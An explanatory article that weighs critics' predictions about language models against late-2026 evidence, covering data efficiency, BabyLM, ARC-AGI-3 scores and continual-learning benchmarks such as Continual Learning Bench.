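# Critics' claims about language models that have largely held up

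## What did the critics predict, and when does a prediction count as having held up?

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they are the core of products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers were arguing about the limits of such networks long before those products existed. Some of the critics' predictions have failed, chiefly those about reasoning and mathematics. Five others have largely held up as of the end of 2026: language models need far more data than people do, do not keep learning in any lasting way after release, have not given robots manual dexterity, are brittle on long tasks in real settings, and are unevenly reliable.

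### How a language model is made and used

A neural network is a large mesh of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the AI news site Transformer, defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. Much of the dispute over the critics' claims is about whether anything else counts as learning.

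In pretraining, the first training stage, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and its weights are adjusted according to how far off each prediction was. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that pretraining is appealing because there is a vast amount of such text and nobody has to think hard about which parts to use.

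Companies then train the model further. The method that matters most for the critics' claims is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a programming task with tests that the finished code must pass. It makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps of thought and action. An automatic check grades the result, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step. In the simple version of the method, as Sutskever pointed out, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. It also learns rather little from each rollout, so training takes a lot of computing power.

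A language model's weights stop changing at release, so a user's praise for an answer has no effect on them. A model that updated itself after every conversation would be easy for malicious users to corrupt, Transformer notes, and even friendly users would probably make it lose earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Besides its weights, a released model can draw on its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about 25 novels. A model can pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the window and do it better, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in-context learning in 2020. Products add a kind of memory by storing notes from past conversations in a separate database and putting the relevant ones back into the window. Transformer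 compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a robot. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses a stricter definition. In an October 2025 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy described an agent as almost an employee or an intern, and thought the much-advertised "year of agents" would more likely be a decade.

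### The critics and their dated statements

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made the fullest early list. His paper *Deep Learning* (2018) set out ten concerns about neural networks with many layers, the family that includes language models. He wrote that such systems were "data hungry", that their answers "often cannot be fully trusted", and that robots mostly failed to apply abstract plans in new surroundings. He attributed many of the problems to one cause, which was that networks do well on cases close to their training examples but start to break down on cases further away.

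François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed a way to measure intelligence more than it made a prediction. Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill. He proposed measuring how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing a game equally well, the one that needed ten matches is more intelligent by his definition than the one that needed ten million. He built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid.

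In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A machine-learning system, he wrote, needs so many trials that even the rarest combinations of events occur often, and it is still far less reliable than a human driver. Sutskever was still making the comparison three years later, but with ten hours instead of 20. Four months before LeCun's paper, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) estimated that such systems need millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of trials in virtual environments. LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides for Harvard, that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model's output grows longer,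 which matters for long tasks.

Marcus in 2018 and LeCun in 2022 were writing mainly about image classifiers, game-playing systems and self-driving cars. Applying their claims to a chatbot or coding agent built on a language model requires a further inference.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, criticised language models directly. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they mimic people and do not find out for themselves what works. He said their training text shows what a person did in a given situation, but once a model is in use, nothing comparable shows it what the right action was, and unexpected outcomes do not change it. He repeated the point in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, where he scoffed at the hope of getting doctoral-level expertise from a system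 whose weights never change.

Patel and Sutskever are a different sort of critic, since neither opposes language models. In a June essay, Patel (2025) reported spending more than a hundred hours on small language-model tools for his podcast. He strongly praised the newest models' visible trains of thought ("It's actually reasoning!") but complained that models do not improve on the job as a person does. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "explosively bullish in the long term". Sutskever helped start the boom by co-authoring the 2012 image-recognition paper that Marcus credits with reigniting the field. In 2025 he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

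Most of these critics are promoting an alternative. Marcus has long argued for hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based AI. LeCun's position paper proposes his own architecture. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience, and Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview to pursue a different approach from its rivals. These interests don't make the critics wrong, and the overlap in their complaints is some evidence that the faults are real, because they favor rival remedies. But showing that the faults are real would not establish their broader conclusion that the field needs a different approach.

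| Claim | Early statement | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Language models need far more data than people | Deep learning works best with "thousands, millions or even billions of training examples" | Marcus, January 2018 |
| They do not learn durably after release | They "don't get better over time the way a human would" | Patel, June 2025 |
| They do not give robots skilled hands | Robots "generally fail to generalize abstract plans well in novel environments"; teaching a real robot a new skill quickly "seems very out of reach" | Marcus, January 2018; Sutskever to Patel, November 2025 |
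| They are brittle on long real-world tasks | In 2026 and 2027 they will still be unable to see "a week long and quite involved project" on a computer through from start to finish | Patel, June 2025 |
| Their reliability is uneven | Deep learning is "quite good at some large fraction of a given domain, yet easily fooled" | Marcus, January 2018 |

On robots, Marcus was writing about plans, and Sutskever about how fast a robot can learn. Sutskever also granted that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation. So a video of a robot doing one difficult thing with its fingers does not refute either of them. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar kitchen, or that learns a new manual skill in an afternoon, would count against them.

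### What counts as holding up

A prediction has held up if a critic made it in advance, it was specific enough to be proven wrong, and it is still true of the newest systems anyone has measured.

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's 2018 appraisal contain the words "thus far", so they describe the field as it stood. They amount to a forecast only when combined with his conclusion that deep learning had no general answer to cases outside its training examples, and that the field would have to look elsewhere. Patel's complaint likewise described the products of mid-2025, but he also made two dated forecasts. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices, and even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Neither date has arrived,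 and a forecast made at even odds is hard to refute with one outcome anyway.

The critics' predictions count for more because well-placed people forecast the opposite. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after release, "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to Patel, Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also expected reliable computer-using agents by the end of that year. Anyone who said in 2025 that these problems would outlast 2026 was disagreeing with people who build the models and could have been proved wrong.

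Many predictions carry much less risk of being wrong. Around New Year 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the coming year, sorted by confidence. Among those he considered safest were that unreliability, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI. One transcript showing such a failure is enough to make each of those predictions true. Others were riskier because somebody could check them against a threshold. For example, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had just made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

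A year later Marcus graded his own high-confidence predictions and gave himself sixteen out of seventeen. The score is fair evidence that he was not badly wrong about 2025, but weak evidence for much beyond that, because he was the only judge and about half of the predictions concern profits, regulation, lawsuits, electricity or jobs, which have little to do with what the models can do. He wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" but gave no figure for how reliable they were or would have needed to be. He does admit misses elsewhere, and called himself "flat out wrong" about investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI.

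For 2026 Marcus predicted that human-level general AI would not arrive that year or the next, and that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product". He expected these predictions to be less accurate than his last list, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

Critics and their readers forget the requirement about the newest systems most often. In 1997 Marcus trained small three-layer networks to copy a number from input to output. He showed them only even numbers, and they failed on every odd one; given 15, for example, a network returned 14. In 2017 the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Both results were real, but the first was about three-layer networks, and nobody uses the models in the second any more.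 Findings like these can suggest what to test next, but they cannot show that a critic is right about a system released last month.

ARC, a test designed by the critics' own side, shows the same thing. The best models struggled with its first version for several years. Reasoning models then came close to a full score, and two harder versions followed, as *PotARCin* (2026) recounts. The early scores therefore describe models that are no longer in use. A high score can also mislead. *PotARCin* returns to the original puzzles to test whether a model that produces the right grid has a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. A high score is good evidence that a limit has weakened, but the critics' claim may be broader than what the benchmark tests.

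Each claim gets one of three grades. A claim "holds" if it is still true of current systems in roughly the form the critic gave it. It "holds in weaker form" if the fault the critic described remains but is smaller, or now appears in only some of the cases the claim covered. It has "fallen" if current systems do what the critic said they could not.

Some parts of a claim can hold up while others don't. Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for large amounts of data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears that definition once can immediately say whether any friend has a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning in 2018 had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. That part of his criticism no longer holds, because a user can now type the definition and the model will apply it through in-context learning.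 But the model needed an enormous amount of text before it could do this, so the part about quantity has to be measured separately.

The grade also depends on what counts as the system. When an interviewer on the Sequoia podcast suggested to Sutton that chatbots store memories about their users and learn in context, he answered, "Their weights never change." That is correct for an ordinary released model, but it makes a poor test because it will stay correct as long as companies choose to freeze the weights, however useful the product becomes. Patel's version can be proved wrong, because it concerns whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand the show and its audience as well as a human editor does. If stored notes and a long context window achieved that, the claim would be false, whatever happened to the weights. People use notebooks and search engines to do their jobs,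 and it would be odd to deny a machine the same, so "language model" here means the whole product, including its tools and memory, and "the model alone" means the model without them.

By these standards the critics did badly on reasoning and mathematics. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" on commonsense questions, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he still said that generative AI does not work for everyday formal reasoning about the world. By September 2025 a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel reminded Sutton, and models have since gone well beyond competition problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the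 consequences of acting in the world.

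## How much more data do language models need than people?

When critics call language models data hungry, they may mean that pretraining takes too much text, that reinforcement learning takes too many attempts, or that a finished model needs too many examples in its context window to do something new. Developers pretrain models on at least tens of thousands of times more text than a child hears, and during reinforcement learning a model practises each task far more often than a student does. But within the context window, the best models of late 2026 can work out a small unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person.

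### Pretraining text and the words a child hears

Meta pretrained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. If a child hears about 100 million words, Llama 3's token count is 150,000 times as large. The ratio would be somewhat lower if Llama's text were also counted in words, since English text has more tokens than words.

The figure for children depends on the age chosen. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite research suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. A Wellesley College web page, *AI Learning Efficiency*, gets 105 million words by the age of four by assuming that children hear 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which its author considers absurdly high. Choosing a different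 age might double or halve the ratio, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

Patel's ratio is larger. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumed that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He put the newest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and called the difference close to a million-fold. His figures give ratios from 50,000 (for 10 trillion tokens) to a million (for 200 trillion), so a million is near the top of his range. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he dropped the qualification and wrote that models in training are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans".

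Both counts leave out what a child sees, touches and does, whatever evolution built in, and a model's reinforcement learning. Llama 3 can also answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no five-year-old can, so some of those 15 trillion tokens went toward knowledge a child doesn't have. One way around this is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

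### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard text for the larger track: 29 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation. A model may go through the text up to ten times, for a total of a billion words. The organisers added this limit in 2025, partly because no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times. The limit is still generous, since a child normally hears a sentence once.

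The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has a single fault, like "the dogs barks". The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best entry scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. Some entries in the 2025 challenge did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This counts against the critics, because it means a model can learn most everyday grammar from as many words as a child might hear.

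Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. Linguists who argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar point to patterns that children seldom hear but still get right. On a test of such patterns, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it did barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't fix this weakness with questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently good grammar still takes "inhuman amounts of data".

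Models trained on this budget also miss a lot of what speakers mean. Raha Askari and others, whose study won an award from Charpentier and colleagues, tested whether such models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. The models also don't reliably learn in context. The internal mechanisms for that seem to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the amount of text in the larger track. A BabyLM model probably couldn't use the word "schmister" after seeing Marcus's definition once, as a child can.

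Progress has also been slow. In the 100-million-word track of the 2025 challenge, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 reached by the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. In the smaller track, the winner beat that baseline by one point. But only 15 participants submitted models, and the large AI companies have little reason to try because they have plenty of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

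### Attempts in reinforcement learning

A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a model attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, according to Patel. GRPO strengthens whatever led to success, so it works only if some of the attempts succeed. Companies therefore first pay experts to write worked examples and marking schemes. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even a simple one such as tidying up a Word document. He bases this on the kinds of jobs that the data companies Mercor and Surge advertise, and gives no figures from inside a lab.

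If the estimate is even roughly right, this gap is harder to excuse than the one in pretraining, because the model has already acquired broad knowledge by this stage. As Patel puts it, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is weaker than it looks, because the teenager also has about 16 years of experience moving through the world. Patel counts those years and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the gap to network size, since smaller networks need more data. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory in the car, so it is more than a thousand times smaller than a brain if one weight counts as one synapse.

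Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after spending the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and watching videos. The essay's author thought it 60% likely that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is much less data than Waymo has used, but hundreds of times more than 30 hours.

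EfficientZero V2 (2024), a system that plays Atari video games, learns to predict how a game will respond to each move and uses those predictions to simulate moves before choosing one. After about two hours of real play per game, its mean score across the games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1. It still did badly at some games that need long exploration before any reward.

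So neural networks don't always need millions of real trials, but they may need a great many simulated ones. Patel notes that EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real game. Byrnes thinks those should count. AlphaZero, an earlier program, learned chess and Go from tens of millions of games against itself, and he would still consider that number important if all but a hundred had taken place "in its head". He has a point when the comparison is with the brain, but only the real trials matter to someone whose robot breaks when it falls. Even so, an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a kitchen or an office, and language models have no general simulator of the world to practise in.

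### Why a model learns more from its context window

A model that needed trillions of tokens in training can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context window. Patel explains part of the difference by comparing how much the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores for each token of training data and for each token in its context window.

- **In the weights:** 70 billion weights at 16 bits each make 1.12 trillion bits. Divided among 15 trillion training tokens, that leaves about 0.075 bits per token.
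- **In the context window:** for each token, the model keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers at each of its 80 layers, so that later steps can look the token up. That makes 163,840 numbers at two bytes each, or 320 kilobytes, which is about 2.6 million bits.
- **The ratio:** 2.6 million divided by 0.075 is about 35 million.

One definition of "schmister" is enough when it is in the context window, because the model can go back to any detail of the sentence. During training, a single sentence leaves almost no trace, and what remains is mostly what it has in common with many other sentences.

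The ratio measures storage, though, rather than learning. A video camera records far more of a lecture than a student remembers, without understanding any of it. The ratio would also have doubled if Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, even if the model had become no better at learning in context. It is more useful as a measure of how much storage in-context learning needs. A million tokens would take up more than 300 gigabytes, and the model's weights keep none of that information when the session ends, which is a problem for a system meant to improve from one job to the next.

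### ARC-AGI-3 and learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test that directly measures how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

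The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median count among those who finished a level became the human baseline. A model's score for a level is the baseline divided by the model's count, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels carry more weight. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each one, but an average person would not score 100%.

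When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both newer models still scored below 0.5%. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
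| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The 100% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no other ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6.2. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI reported that the model overtook Claude Opus 5 once it could keep its reasoning. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of what looked like slow learning was due to the loss of earlier reasoning.

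ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after models began finishing the games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on where objects were and how they interacted, in a shorthand it had made up for each game.

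There are reasons to be cautious about the 99.9% score. The test counts only actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. The run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. A developer could also train a model on thousands of machine-made games of the same kind. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. By Chollet's definition, a model trained this way would deserve less credit for the same score.

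Many cheaper models still do badly. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored under 3% in October. In the foundation's offline competition, where a system has to run on a single graphics processor and finish within nine hours, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations don't.

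Even so, Chollet's side designed this test to expose inefficient learning, and the best models passed it within eight months. The claim that models need more data than people still holds for training, but no longer for learning within a session, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Defenders of language models often answer that evolution was humanity's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution could instead have given people a better way of learning, such as an appetite for novelty. Game-playing programs with a built-in reward for novelty eventually beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, including some at which earlier programs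 had failed. But critics say that models lack a better way of learning, so defenders who credit evolution with providing one concede the critics' point.

Adults learn new tasks quickly partly because of knowledge they have picked up during their lives. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and keys. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison between an experienced adult and an untrained network. It doesn't shrink the gap in pretraining, however, because people learn what ladders and keys are for during the same childhood in which they encounter their 100 million words.

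A child also takes in far more than words. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio of Llama 3's training text to human input falls from 150,000 to 150. The LessWrong essay argues that the total plausibly matches or exceeds what the largest models train on. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert a second of eyesight into tokens.

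Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, although Byrnes roughly recalls that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. This is strong evidence against the idea that the volume of sensory data makes the difference. It is weaker evidence about the kind of experience, since a blind child still handles objects, asks questions and gets answers. BabyLM has a track that adds captioned pictures to the text, and no entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025. However, the 2025 track had only one entry, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

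Another objection is that brains are simply bigger. A human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, Patel guesses that the largest models have around 5 trillion weights, and larger models do learn more from the same text. He tested this with the formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

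E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computing power between size and data most efficiently, the size term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its old value without raising the error. Because the data term shrinks slowly as D grows, the developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or between eight and nine. Patel rounds this to ten. If the formula still applies to models far larger than any in the study, size alone can't account for a gap of tens of thousands. The formula also describes one way of training, and a better method could have a different curve.

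The most practical objection is that the ratio, even if correct, doesn't matter. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, Patel writes, but a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He accepts this argument for common tasks, where a company can collect or generate as many practice examples as it needs. The argument doesn't work for knowledge that exists in only one place. A model learning how a particular firm handles late-paying customers has only that firm's records to learn from, and there are no other buyers to share the cost.

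## Do deployed models get better with experience?

A person who chases late payments for a firm is usually much better at it after six months than in the first week. A released language model starts its hundredth session at that firm with the same weights it had in the first, so it can improve only through something outside the weights, such as notes or saved conversations. Critics claim that these substitutes fall well short of what the employee gains over those months.

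### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He had used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

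He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. When a pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy is a little unfair to language models, which start with far more ability than a beginner. They are more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band, who can get a lot out of a page of notes. Patel also found that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but they became good after he showed it his own version of a paragraph. The model lost whatever it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

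Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, the Anthropic researcher, had told him that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even in that case, because data on those tasks is easy to collect. Patel thought a model might do many of a job's subtasks fairly well, but couldn't build up the context that makes someone a useful employee. He also doubted that training it separately on each subtask would help much, because nobody had to build a special training course for every part of his editors' work.

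### How products carry experience forward

The simplest way to let a deployed model use its past experience is to leave everything in the context window, but the window eventually fills up, and a new session starts with an empty one.

When the context window is nearly full, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. The summary usually keeps the conclusions but often loses the reasons for them. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't explain why they had made it.

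A model can write notes that last beyond the session, recording, for example, that a company prefers to communicate in German or where to find its documentation. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from the LessWrong community, explains why writing these notes is difficult. The model has to work out what it learned in the session and what was already in its weights, then guess how a fresh copy of itself will react to the note.

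A product can also store far more than fits in the context window and retrieve the relevant parts, but this only works if the search finds them. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, traced one such failure. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every type of puzzle it encountered. But the agent software showed it only six stored entries at a time, and selected them before it had any information about the next puzzle. The model received the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle type came back.

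An agent that retrieves the wrong lesson from memory can do worse than one that retrieves nothing. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a series of code-repair tests, an agent with one memory for all types of task did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. An agent that filed each lesson under a type of task and retrieved it only for that type did better than both.

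### How Continual Learning Bench measures improvement

An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been that good from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by running each system with and without its history. The benchmark has six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure that a system can't know from its training but can discover as it works.

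| Series | Length | What there is to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a database of product reviews | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Bugs in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Clinical studies of an invented disease | 20 studies | Which traits predict survival across studies |
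| Two-player poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Sales forecasts for a furniture chain | 12 years | How fast sales grow by product and city |

A system works through each series once while keeping whatever history, notes or files it likes. It also does every task from a fresh start. The gain is the difference in reward:

gain = reward with history − reward without history

A system that already does well without history has less room to improve, so the benchmark divides the average gain by the room that was left:

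normalized gain = (average reward with history − average reward without history) / (maximum reward − average reward without history)

In the database series, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer earns the share of those 15 queries that the system didn't use, so a correct answer after three queries earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 points over the 40 questions with its history and 8.20 without it.

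- **Average reward:** 22.05/40 = 0.551 with history, and 8.20/40 = 0.205 without.
- **Gain:** 0.551 − 0.205 = 0.346 per question.
- **Room to improve:** the maximum reward is 1, so 1 − 0.205 = 0.795.
- **Normalized gain:** 0.346/0.795 = 43.6%.

No one can score 100% here, because that would require answering even the first question correctly without looking at the database. A normalized gain of 43.6% may therefore be closer to good human performance than it sounds. A human baseline would settle this, but according to the benchmark's public page, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, one was still in preparation in late November 2026, and only for some of the tasks.

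### A quarter of the available improvement

The best systems on the public leaderboard had an average normalized gain of 24.1% across the six series. The paper's figures differ slightly for most systems, with 25.4% for the best, so the table uses only leaderboard figures.

| How the system keeps its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 24.1% | 18.9% |
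| A notepad that the model updates at each turn | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | – | 22.4% |
| ACE, which revises a playbook after each task | – | 7.7% |
| A coding agent with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 24.1% | 12.0% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The leaderboard supports that conclusion for the notepad and for ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 a run. The evidence against Mem0 is weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a lower total reward than plain context but a higher gain, and the difference in gain is smaller than the paper's margins of error.

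Asawa offered a tentative explanation in an August talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Systems that do a lot of extra processing may fill the context with unrelated material, and it may be harder for a model to revise something it has already written down with confidence.

History helped most in radio monitoring and sales forecasting, where much of the benefit comes from keeping data that a fresh session would lack. In the sales series, for example, the system sees one store's figures for one year at a time and needs the earlier years to estimate growth. History helped least in the clinical studies, where the system had to combine evidence from studies that named and coded their variables differently. In poker, history could greatly reduce winnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds, the usual unit for poker winnings, over 120 hands with a notepad, but 317 when it started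 every hand fresh.

Some failures involve outdated knowledge. Halfway through the database series, the benchmark adds a column of new electronics prices but leaves the old prices in place, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. It also splits some dates into separate columns and replaces one of the tables. The system gets a warning that the database has changed, Asawa said in the talk, and it finds out when an answer is wrong. Even so, according to the paper, systems commonly stick to early, incorrect conclusions.

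Systems also made the opposite mistake and overreacted to their latest result. One agent lowered its forecast for sales of a king-size bed frame in New York to a flat 228 or so a year. After its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast that sales would instead grow by about 16% a year and reach 580 by 2040. Each score covered 75 forecasts at once, so a drop of 0.009 gave the agent almost no information about bed frames and was a poor reason to depart from the longer record.

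### Newer models and other tests

As of late November 2026, the leaderboard listed no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Asawa's team designed the tasks so that a stronger model would gain more only if it was also better at learning, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. But newer models may well be better at learning. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning within a session, rose steeply after May. A system with its full history in context relies on the same kind of learning, so the leaderboard probably understates what the newest models could do.

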